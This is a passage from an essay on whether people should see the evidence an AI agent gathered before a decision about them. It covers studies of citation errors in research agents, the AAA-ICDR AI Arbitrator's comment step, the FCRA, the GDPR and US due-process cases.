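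Hirsch and colleagues ran 20 questions through each system. Of the sentences that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's errors, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit ran entirely on a much smaller model, and hallucinations made up 95% of its errors. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

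The software attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. This probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because the trace stops at the first fault it reaches. If the researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the software attributes the error only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues sampled, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. The software's classifications matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

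The most reliable material in AI-Q was text copied from a single page. Only 3.8% of these extracts had faults, while 62% of sentences in summaries that combined several pages did. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher's notes, the share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but this gain is less certain because each figure has a standard error of about four points.

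### From a laptop model to leading agents

A model also makes mistakes when it sees too little of a page. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave 63 research questions to an agent built on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters that runs on a laptop. The cited papers supported 45% of the agent's claims when it saw the first 400 characters of each retrieved paper, and 58% when it saw the first 1,500. Giving the agent the right papers instead of having it search made no difference at that length. Even in the best case, about 42% of cited claims lacked support, or nearer 35% according to a second automated judge.

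These figures are weak evidence about the software a council would buy in late 2026. Chaganti tested one very small model, with one random seed, on research papers. The model could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Leading models can process much longer texts and follow instructions better. The effect of showing the model more text is more likely to hold for them, since no model can include a qualification that its software cut off.

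AI research agents often cite pages without opening them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer stronger models. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sol 28%. Luna relied mostly on search-result snippets, with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 fetched 2% of its cited pages and Opus 5.5 about 1%, but both may have read more, because Anthropic's search tool also returns encrypted page text that outsiders cannot inspect.

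The study measured *smoothing*, which means drawing conclusions stronger than the evidence supports. A judge model scored each report's main conclusions from 1 to 5, where 3 means an important qualification is missing. Across four sets of questions, the share scoring 3 or more was 23 to 32% for Luna, 25 to 27% for Sol, 45 to 54% for Opus 5.5, 46 to 60% for Sonnet 5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true shares may be lower. Giving the model the full text of its sources and telling it to match its conclusions to them cut the share from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone reduced the share much less.

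These were open-ended research questions with mixed evidence, while whether Harris has a conviction is a narrow question of fact. Agents can still make errors on narrow claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested leading agents on biomedical questions and found that almost every paper they cited existed, but 15.9% of those papers did not support the claim. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

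### What the evidence file must hold

An evidence file is useful if someone can use it to repeat this kind of tracing for one person's case. It should start with every query the agent ran and all the results, including those the agent never opened. If an agent searched for Harris's convictions but never checked whether the convicted man was the applicant, a reviewer will be able to see that from the queries.

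For each page, the file needs a dated copy of the text and a record of how much of it each model received. A link is not enough, because downloading a page again can produce a different version or run into a paywall. Hirsch and colleagues therefore worked from copies they had stored during the run. Chaganti also gave the whole collection a hash, a short code computed from the content. Changing a single character changes the code, so a council could use a hash to show that nobody had altered a copy since the decision.

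The file also needs the passages and notes that sub-agents sent one another, in order, with the name of the model that wrote each one. Without them, an official could see that a claim was missing from the cited page but not how it got into the draft.

The file should also include material that the agent saw but did not cite. MS-Agent can already record some of this in its notes, which have a field for contradicting evidence, and in a record of conflicts between sources and how it resolved them. These records would help an affected person, but MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cite internal note numbers that readers cannot look up.

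If the council had used an agent of this kind, Harris's file might look like this.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Queries | "Paul Harris taxi driver conviction", with its ten results; no query includes the applicant's date of birth |
| Pages opened | Two newspaper reports of the trial, another council's list of revoked licences, and 31 documents from the council's own files |
| Dated copy | Full text of the first trial report as it stood on 3 March; the opening paragraph gives the man's age as 52 and names his home town |
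| Passage passed on | Paragraphs five to seven, which describe the assault and the sentence |
| Researcher's note | "The applicant has a 2019 conviction for assaulting a passenger" |
| Seen but not cited | The list of revoked licences, which includes a Paul Harris in 2019; a passenger's letter thanking the applicant for returning a wallet |
| Draft | "The applicant has a conviction for assault", citing the first trial report |

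The mistake began in the researcher's note, which misidentified a taxi driver called Paul Harris as the applicant. The opening paragraph might have prevented this, but the searcher did not pass it on. Harris could correct the error using only the dated copy.

The list of revoked licences helps him too. He has held his own council's licence for eleven years, so an entry showing that another council revoked the licence of a Paul Harris in 2019 suggests that two men share the name. The duty to disclose covers adverse material, so on its own it might not require the council to send the list. Criminal law goes further in some countries. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. The argument for a similar rule is strong when an agent does the research, because the official may never learn that the favourable page exists.

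An agent's written reasoning cannot replace a record of what it read, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Some commercial products would not let a council keep such a file. Singha Roy and colleagues could not measure which pages Gemini Deep Research opened, because Google's developer interface returned only the final report and its links. Anthropic's encrypted search results create a similar gap. A council could avoid both problems by deciding, before it buys a system, to connect the model to a search tool that the council runs itself, so that every page passes through its own servers.

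### Why a full log is not yet notice

Notice means telling people what the case against them is in a form they can answer. A complete log could be too long to do this. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, the documents that Sonnet 5 cited for a single report came to about 324,000 tokens, or very roughly 240,000 words. Reading them would take about 16 hours, not counting any pages the agent saw but did not cite. With a log that long, Harris would have to search for one paragraph while trying to keep his job.

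The log would also contain other people's information. Ten years of complaints include passengers' names and addresses, which Harris usually does not need. He does need the convicted man's age and home town, which a newspaper has already published. Automatically removing every personal detail would delete his best evidence. As with secret evidence in asylum cases, someone has to judge what the person needs in order to reply.

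A dated copy records what the agent read but not later changes to the page. If the newspaper adds a correction after the agent's visit, an official who relies on the stored copy will miss it. The software should fetch important pages again shortly before the official signs and flag any differences.

A council that kept no log of what its agent read cannot reliably reconstruct one by running the agent again. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test in which several agents each ran the same search for scientific papers five times. Depending on the run, Claude Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of the papers on an expert-chosen list, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5% and 37%. If a second run on Harris's application never opened the trial report, the first run might still have opened it.

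### How much to send

The advantage of sending everything is that nobody at the council can leave out an awkward page. This suits a company with lawyers and software that can search the log. But it leaves most licence applicants to find the problem themselves, though they have the least time and experience.

Another option is to send only the sources with high attribution scores. This keeps the bundle short, but it can miss relevant sources, since several reports of the same trial can all get low scores. Selecting the sources that most increased the likelihood of refusal would also leave out favourable evidence. The list of revoked licences, for example, would have a negative score for refusal if it made refusal less likely, and a score of about zero if the model ignored it.

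The best option for most people is probably a short summary, with the full file available on request. The summary would set out each point against the applicant, quote the passage behind it with its source and date, and include anything in the file in the applicant's favour. Singha Roy and colleagues used a similar method to collect evidence. One model looked for passages that supported a claim, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. The extracts were between a tenth and a fifth as long as the cited documents. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using only these extracts, the reports improved at least as much as they did with the full documents. This suggests that a short selection can keep most of what matters, although people replying to a council are in a different position from models revising research reports.

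The summary could still repeat the agent's mistakes. Quoting the original text is safer than paraphrasing it, because AI-Q's notes were wrong much more often than its extracts. An automatic check would catch only some of the remaining errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gave eight models a deliberately hard test of judging whether a cited page supports a claim. They scored between 0.65 and 0.75 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed support and false approval. Harris should therefore get the whole trial report with the summary, including the paragraph that gives the other man's age.

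Offering the full file on request helps only people who know what to ask for. Harris would not request a list of revoked licences he had never heard of. The council could attach an index with one line for each page the agent opened, giving its title, its source and whether the draft cited it. An index of two hundred pages would fill only a few sheets, and a taxi driver would notice an entry for another council's list of revoked licences.

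## A comment step before the award: the AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

Parties who use the AI Arbitrator, an American arbitration service, see the AI summaries of their case and can comment on them before anyone decides it, whereas asylum applicants in Britain do not see the AI summary of their own interview. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private arbitrations, launched the service in November 2025 with its international division, the ICDR. Despite the service's name, a human arbitrator signs every award. It began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone.

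### From consent to signature

Suppose a roofing firm replaces rotten timber that its contract did not mention and sends an $80,000 bill to the builder who hired it. The contract requires written approval for extra work. The builder's site manager had emailed "go ahead", but the builder refuses to pay. The case would go as follows, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page on the service, *AI Arbitrator*.

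1. Both sides agree to use the service, and so consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI that a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. If the builder declines, the roofer gets back the $2,500 filing fee and can use ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it.
2. The roofer files a statement, exhibits and legal authorities within ten business days. The builder has ten more to respond, and the roofer another ten to reply.
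3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law in each side's filings, and each side confirms or edits the result.
4. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline. Both sides can comment on it, and the arbitrator sees their comments.
5. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit. It then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
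6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
7. The arbitrator signs the award, which is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

The AAA improved the order of these steps in February 2026, when it began requiring the AI to wait until the comment stage is over before drafting the award. Under its original *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the AI could draft the award as soon as the parties had finished filing, so an arbitrator might have read the roofer's correction with a complete draft against the roofer already on the screen.

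### What the parties see

The comment step is limited because the parties do not see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the key issues, as the AAA explains on its web page.

| Material | Do the parties see it before the award? |
|---|---|
| The other side's statements, exhibits and authorities | Yes, in the ordinary exchange of filings |
| AI summaries of the filings and of the whole case | Yes, and they can comment |
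| AI analysis of the key issues | No |
| Draft award | No |
| Past awards used to train the system | The rules do not provide for it |

A losing party might not see the hidden material afterwards either. It can ask for copies of the case documents on the platform, but the AAA decides which of them are confidential. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify in court. If the arbitrator had signed the draft without reading the exhibits, the roofer would have little chance of proving it.

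### Material from outside the filings

Rule 6(c) allows the AI and the arbitrator to consider only the "position, argument, and evidence" in the parties' submissions. For facts, this limit protects the parties better than a duty to disclose would, because it keeps new material out. A newspaper article like the one about the other Paul Harris could enter the case only if one side filed it, and the other side would then see it.

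Rule 6(c) is less clear about law. It omits "legal authority", which the rules elsewhere list separately from evidence and argument. Read literally, it does not stop the system from looking up cases or statutes that neither side cited. Diana Didia, the AAA's technology chief, said in the association's March 2026 interview *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that its models are "constrained to defined corpora" and use retrieval-augmented generation for legal reasoning. The interview does not identify the corpora, which might contain only the parties' filings or might include a law library.

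It is also unclear what role past awards play. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert input, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). McKinsey, whose AI division helped build the system, describes turning arbitrators' methods of assessing evidence into prompts and agents. "Training" could therefore mean adjusting a model on the awards, writing instructions based on them, or both.

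For the roofer, it matters whether the system also retrieves individual awards. General lessons from 1,500 cases resemble an experienced arbitrator's background knowledge, which is outside the duty to disclose. But if the system retrieved and relied on an old award holding that a site manager's email was not written approval, the roofer would have something specific to answer. The roofer could point out that the earlier contract had named a different person to approve changes. Arbitration awards are usually private, so the roofer could not find this one itself. The AAA should say whether the system can retrieve past awards during a case. If it can, the parties should get copies with the names removed.

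### Savings, expansion and missing numbers

The AAA advertises cases that finish 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, and its headline range for cost savings is now 35 to 45%. It does not explain how many cases it compared to get these figures, or with what. The AAA calls the 20 to 25% and 35% figures "early results from the AI Arbitrator". But the same 20 to 25% and "35% or greater" appeared as results of "early testing" in its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, so they cannot have started as measurements of real cases.

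The AAA also told reporters that case time can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). A drop from 60 days to 45 saves 25%, but a drop between the midpoints of the ranges saves 44%, so this claim matches the earlier one only at the edges of the ranges. The timetable in the rules is longer than 30–45 days. If a builder takes ten business days to agree, the three rounds of filing and five days for the award bring the total to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting time for comments on a summary. The parties can finish sooner by filing early, but they control 40 of those 45 days, which limits how much time faster analysis can save.

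The service's scope has grown faster than its caseload. As of March 2026 it had not issued an award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. By early December it also accepted commercial disputes, though still only those with two parties and no live witnesses. In July it accepted only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California.

The AAA does not appear to have published how many awards its arbitrators have signed since March, how often a party's comment changed a summary, or how often an arbitrator changed the result in a draft. The platform handles the comments, drafts and edits, so the AAA could probably count them all. In December 2025, Bridget McCormack, its chief executive at the time, promised a white paper by an academic who had tested the system. A year later, the resources listed on the service's web page did not include one.

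### Checking a summary and answering evidence

Suppose the AI's summary of the roofing dispute leaves out the site manager's email. The roofer would notice at once and put it back, but the builder would have no reason to. The comment step can also catch software faults. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 list a known problem in which a case page may wrongly show that the claimant never filed a position statement, and a claimant who saw that page would surely object.

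Now suppose the AI summarises both sides' positions correctly, and both confirm this. The builder has argued only that $80,000 is too much. The AI then concludes that the site manager had no authority to approve extra work, and the draft award rejects the claim. The roofer has a good answer, because a safety plan among the exhibits names the site manager as the builder's authorised representative. But the roofer filed the plan for another reason and never mentioned this line. The roofer learns of the problem only from the signed award, when the arbitrator can correct only clerical and arithmetic errors.

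The Iranian sailor in *SZBEL* had much the same problem. The list of key issues that the parties receive could prevent this. The roofer could point to the safety plan if the list included "Did the site manager have authority to approve the work?", but would probably have nothing to add if it included only "Is the builder liable for the extra work?" The usefulness of the comment step therefore depends heavily on how specific the AI makes the list.

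The parties' main chance to answer evidence is the exchange of filings, where each side reads what the other has submitted, rather than the comment step. But the roofer's final reply may include new exhibits supporting its claim, and the builder has no right to file a response unless it has brought a counterclaim. If the roofer produced a second email at that stage, the builder could comment only on the AI's summary of it. A comment that the summary is accurate but the email is a forgery might not count, because Rule 6(c) limits the decision to the parties' submissions and the rules do not list comments among them. An arbitrator could probably allow an extra response, since the rules leave situations they do not address to the AAA or the arbitrator, but it would be better for the rules to include a right to respond to new exhibits.

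The same comment step would not have helped Paul Harris. The council would have sent him an accurate summary of his application form, medical certificate and driving record, and he would have confirmed it without seeing the article about the other man. Arbitration avoids this problem by limiting the evidence to what the parties file, but a licensing office cannot, because it has to look into applicants' backgrounds.

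McCormack's main argument for the comment step is about respect. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, she describes the system setting out a party's claims, evidence and legal arguments and then asking, "Did I get it right?" Like Barnett, she argues that people accept defeat more readily when they feel heard, and she adds that courts have too many cases to offer this. The comment step is a real advantage over a judgment that misstates a party's case on the first page. But software can restate an argument accurately and then give it no weight. If parties come to trust the result because they checked the summary and found it good, they still haven't been able to check the part of the process that produced the decision.

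### The arbitrator's responsibility

The AAA responds to most of these worries by saying that a human decides. Its arbitrators receive special training, and each is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before issuing the award. According to the law firm Dechert, the arbitrator reads the case summary and the parties' comments before directing the AI to produce its legal analysis and draft. This order is sensible because the arbitrator can form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

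Holding the arbitrator responsible gives the roofer someone to blame, but the arbitrator still doesn't know the safety plan as well as the roofer does. A careful arbitrator might find the line while reading the exhibits, though drafting, reviewing and signing the award normally have to fit into five business days.

*AAA ICDR® Introduces an AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm KJK, raises the risk that arbitrators will rely too heavily on the AI. *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion article on the American Arbitration Association (AAA) website, responds to the charge of rubber-stamping by expressing the hope that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an experiment. They may well be at first, but vigilance that comes from novelty is likely to fade as they decide more cases, and the AAA has not published any figures on it. The human check also depends partly on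 the software that enforces it. The July release notes describe a fault, since fixed, that let arbitrators move on to setting the amount of an award before completing the required feedback on the key issues.

An American party's best chance to correct a mistake is before the arbitrator signs the award, because mistakes are hard to undo afterward. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. A Quebec court did annul an award over invented cases, but it was applying different law.

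The AAA could show the parties the AI's analysis of the key issues, with the passages and authorities behind each conclusion, and give them five business days to respond. This would lengthen a case that used its full time by about a tenth. The losing side would be tempted to reargue the whole case, so the AAA might limit responses to two pages and to errors or omissions. A more serious objection is that an analysis the arbitrator has edited would reveal part of the arbitrator's secret deliberations. The AAA could avoid this by sending out the AI's version before the arbitrator edits it. Many California judges already go further by publishing tentative rulings before a hearing, where the lawyers argue about what the judge got wrong.

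The AAA already shows this kind of reasoning to customers in another product, the Resolution Simulator, which it announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The simulator applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and produces a simulated decision. The roofer could use it to prepare for the case and read how the AI reasons about the site manager's email, but during the real arbitration, the roofer would not see the analysis that the arbitrator was reading.

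## Showing evidence before a decision or explaining it afterwards: American and European law

The roofer and the builder saw the AI's summaries because they had agreed to rules that required it. People who apply for jobs or loans can rarely negotiate the procedure, so what they see depends on legislation. American employers must show applicants a background report before rejecting them because of it. European law covers more kinds of decision, but most of its protection begins after the decision.

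### A copy of the report before the rejection

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them. Since 1997 it has contained a rule for employers, section 1681b(b)(3), in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*. Suppose Paul Harris moves to Ohio and applies for a hotel front-desk job. The hotel buys a background report that lists another man's conviction.

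1. Before ordering the report, the hotel tells Harris in a separate document that it may do so, and he gives written permission.
2. The hotel certifies to the agency that it will follow the rules, and the agency sends the report.
3. If the hotel intends to reject Harris because of the report, even partly, it first sends him a copy and a written description of his rights.
4. The hotel waits.
5. If it then rejects him, it sends a second notice, which names the agency and tells him that he can dispute the report.

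Harris would see the conviction at step 3, while the hotel could still change its decision. The common-law duty to disclose also requires disclosure before the final decision, but this rule binds a private company. The hotel also has to send the whole report, so nobody needs to work out which line influenced the manager.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced the Act for decades, and *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) collects its staff's interpretations. According to the staff, employers must give applicants the copy even when a criminal record would disqualify them automatically. An employer therefore cannot skip the notice by arguing that the result was already certain, the argument Megarry distrusted in *John v Rees*.

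Harris would dispute the conviction with the agency, not the hotel. The agency must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, or 45 if he sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. If it later restores a deleted item, it must tell him in writing within five business days, and he can add his own statement to the file.

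The wait at step 4 is much shorter than this. The FTC staff found that the Act sets no fixed period but requires some reasonable time to pass. The FTC has suggested that five business days may be reasonable, according to Primerus, a network of law firms. Suppose the hotel sends the copy on Monday 1 June and Harris disputes it on Tuesday. The hotel can reject him on Monday 8 June and hire someone else, while the agency has until 2 July to finish, or 17 July with the extension. Harris would do better to email the manager a photograph of his passport directly, but section 1681b(b)(3) does not require the hotel to read a reply or hold the job open.

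American appeals courts disagree about why applicants must receive a copy of the report before a decision. In *Robertson v. Allied Solutions* (2018), the Seventh Circuit let an applicant sue over a missing copy even though she hadn't claimed the report was wrong, because she had lost the chance to put it in context. In *Schumacher v. SC Data Center* (2022), the Eighth Circuit held that the Act gives applicants no right to explain an accurate report. Under the Eighth Circuit's reading, the Act would protect Harris, whose report was wrong, but not a man whose report correctly lists a conviction from when he was nineteen.

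The Act also has exceptions. A trucking company that has dealt with an applicant only by post, phone or computer can reject them without sending a copy first, but must notify them within three business days. Federal agencies can withhold the copy during a national security investigation if, for example, releasing it would endanger someone's life, though they must hand it over afterwards with any classified parts removed.

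The Act also does not cover employers who check public records themselves, as the FTC staff noted, and this gap is more important for AI. If the hotel's own AI agent found the newspaper article, the hotel would probably have no duty to Harris under this section, but if it bought the same article from an agency, it would have to send him a copy. The duty depends on who compiled the evidence, and a good search agent makes it easier for employers to compile it themselves. The rule would not cover a taxi licence in any case. The U.S. Code counts refusing certain government licences as an adverse action, but it requires only employers to send the copy first.

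### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

A lawsuit in California may extend the rule to companies that score applicants with AI. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among Eightfold's customers. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from online sources, including social media profiles, and uses it to score them. The scores run from 0 to 5 and predict each applicant's "likelihood of success", according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly gives people labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their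 applications.

The plaintiffs argue that these profiles are consumer reports. If so, applicants should have known about them, consented to them and had a chance to correct them. Under this theory, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that the software discriminated against anyone. The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants could claim at least $100 million.

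Eightfold denies the allegations. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises a brief in which Eightfold argued that it is a software company and neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. Eightfold has also said that its platform uses only data that candidates intentionally shared or its customers supplied.

Evidence about where the data came from should settle the factual part of this dispute, but the legal part is harder. The Act's definition of a consumer reporting agency covers companies that evaluate information about people as well as those that assemble it, and scoring a CV for an employer looks like evaluation, whoever supplied the CV. But that reading might also make many recruiters and testing companies consumer reporting agencies, which a court may be reluctant to accept. In 2024 the Consumer Financial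 Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that such hiring scores were likely to be consumer reports. The Trump administration later withdrew the guidance, as TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* reports.

Eightfold moved the case to a federal court in March and filed its final brief in support of dismissal in July. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as undecided on 1 October.

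If the plaintiffs win, applicants could correct a profile that lists the wrong employer or mixes up two people with the same name. Disputing a score of 2 out of 5 would be much harder, because the dispute process covers inaccurate and incomplete information, and it is unclear what would make a 2 inaccurate. If 400 people apply for one post and the software's scores contribute to 399 rejections, the employer would also have to send 399 reports and leave time for replies before rejecting anyone. Sending the reports by email would cost almost nothing, but handling a few dozen careful replies would take a recruiter days.

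### Explanations on request

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 permits them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that include at least the right to ask for human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision".

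The right to contest a decision applies only once the decision exists. People could express a point of view earlier, but the article does not say when and does not require the organisation to show them any evidence first.

Article 22 may not apply to Harris, because an officer signed the draft. His lawyer could rely on the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21, 2023), which concerned a German credit agency. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If the council's officers sign nearly every draft, the same reasoning might apply to the drafts.

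In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated check of her creditworthiness. She asked Dun & Bradstreet for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to receive. The court held that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court handling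 the case, which would decide how much she could see.

An explanation of that kind could help Harris. If the council told him that it would have renewed his licence but for a conviction for assault, he would know that something was wrong. He could also ask for a copy of his personal data, which should include the conviction that the council wrongly recorded as his. But the council could take a month to answer, or up to three in a complex case, and he would have no licence while he waited.

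The GDPR comes closest to early disclosure in Article 14, which covers data an organisation obtained from someone other than the person concerned. The organisation must tell the person within a month, with some exceptions. It has to identify the source and the categories of data, but it doesn't have to send the data itself. It can also decide the case before the month is up. A notice that the council holds "data on criminal convictions, from a newspaper" would probably have been enough to alarm Harris, if it had arrived in time.

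Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also applies when a human decides on the basis of an AI system's output. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and asylum. Taxi licensing does not clearly fit any of these uses. One heading mentions access to self-employment, but the systems listed under it are for recruiting and managing workers.

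An amendment postponed the start of the rules for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 will probably have little effect until then, because it depends on the high-risk category. But it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk rules, so someone may argue that it already applies.

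### The European right to be heard first

European law also gives people a right to be heard before an authority makes a decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights grants this right when an individual measure would affect them adversely. It also gives them access to their file and requires the authority to give reasons.

Article 41 binds the EU's institutions and agencies, not national governments or private companies. But the Court of Justice treats the right to be heard as a general principle of EU law, which national authorities must respect when they apply that law. In *Sopropé* (C-349/07, 2008), Portuguese customs officials demanded unpaid duty from a company that imported shoes from Asia. The court accepted that national law could give importers 8 to 15 days to answer before the authorities decided, as long as that was enough time in the particular case and officials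 properly considered the answer.

In Vienna, a bank that uses an algorithm to refuse a loan must explain the decision if the applicant asks, while a customs office that plans to demand unpaid duty must hear the importer first. Under American law, private employers have almost the reverse of the bank's obligation. They must send the evidence before deciding but need not explain how they weighed it.

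### How early the hearing must come

The US Supreme Court has argued about when a hearing must take place since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before stopping their payments and let them object in writing, but they could appear at a hearing only afterwards. The court held by five to three that the hearing had to come first, because stopping payments during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Written objections were not enough, because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. The court also required the official to decide only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. An AI agent that went on searching for evidence after the hearing would break that rule.

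Justice Black, dissenting, predicted that governments would respond by investigating people exhaustively before granting them benefits, so some who needed help would wait longer for it. This is a serious objection to any duty that makes it slower to take something away. The objection is weaker in Harris's case because the council investigates every renewal anyway.

Six years later the court changed direction in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. The court held that he had no right to an oral hearing beforehand, and set out three factors that American courts still use to decide what due process requires:

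- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard.

The court thought disability benefits mattered less than welfare, since people did not have to be poor to receive them. It also thought medical reports were more reliable than the kind of testimony at issue in *Goldberg*. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped, and that the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

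*Mathews* upheld a procedure that included early disclosure, although lawyers usually cite the case against early hearings. Before stopping payments, the agency told recipients its tentative conclusion and its reasons, summarised the most important evidence, and let them see the file and reply in writing. Eldridge received such a letter and replied. The case is good authority that people do not always need an oral hearing first, but it gives little support to an agency that wants to show them nothing until it has decided.

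*Dixon v. Love* (1977) is more helpful to such an agency. Illinois revoked a truck driver's licence without a prior hearing because he had accumulated too many traffic convictions. The Supreme Court allowed this, partly because he had been able to defend himself in court against each charge. Unlike Harris, the driver did not dispute that the convictions were his.

### A worked example of the three factors

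Suppose a national agency handles 100,000 taxi licence renewals a year and its software drafts 5,000 refusals. The agency now sends its reasons after refusing a renewal, and drivers can appeal. It is considering sending each of the 5,000 drivers the evidence before it decides and giving them ten business days to reply. These figures are invented.

Of the 5,000 draft refusals, 8% rest on a factual mistake that the driver could correct, which makes 400. If the agency asked, 60% of those drivers would reply, and officials would accept 75% of their replies. The number of wrong refusals prevented would be

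5,000 × 0.08 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 180

Sending a notice costs £6, so sending all 5,000 would cost £30,000. The agency would receive 240 replies from drivers whom the software got wrong, and 40% of the other 4,600 drivers would also reply. Reading all 2,080 replies, at £40 each, would cost £83,200. The whole procedure would cost £113,200, or about £630 for each wrong refusal prevented.

To estimate the private interest, suppose that a driver without a licence loses £450 a week. A quarter of wrongly refused drivers appeal, and 80% of those win after twelve weeks. Everyone else who was wrongly refused takes half a year to find work that pays as well. The average loss is then £10,440 per driver, and preventing 180 wrong refusals would save drivers about £1.9 million.

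| | Reasons afterwards | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 400 | 220 |
| Put right on appeal | 80 | 44 |
| Never put right | 320 | 176 |
| Extra cost to the agency | None | £113,200 |
| Extra wait | None | Two weeks for 5,000 drivers |

The 44 successful appeals in the second column may be an overestimate, since drivers who ignore a notice are probably less likely to appeal. Even so, early disclosure is easily worth its cost on these figures, because it would break even if only about one in 210 draft refusals were wrong.

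The result reverses when the stakes are low. If the agency issued parking permits worth £30 to each holder, preventing 180 mistakes would save people £5,400 but still cost £113,200. An explanation and a simple appeal would then be the better choice, at least on grounds of accuracy.

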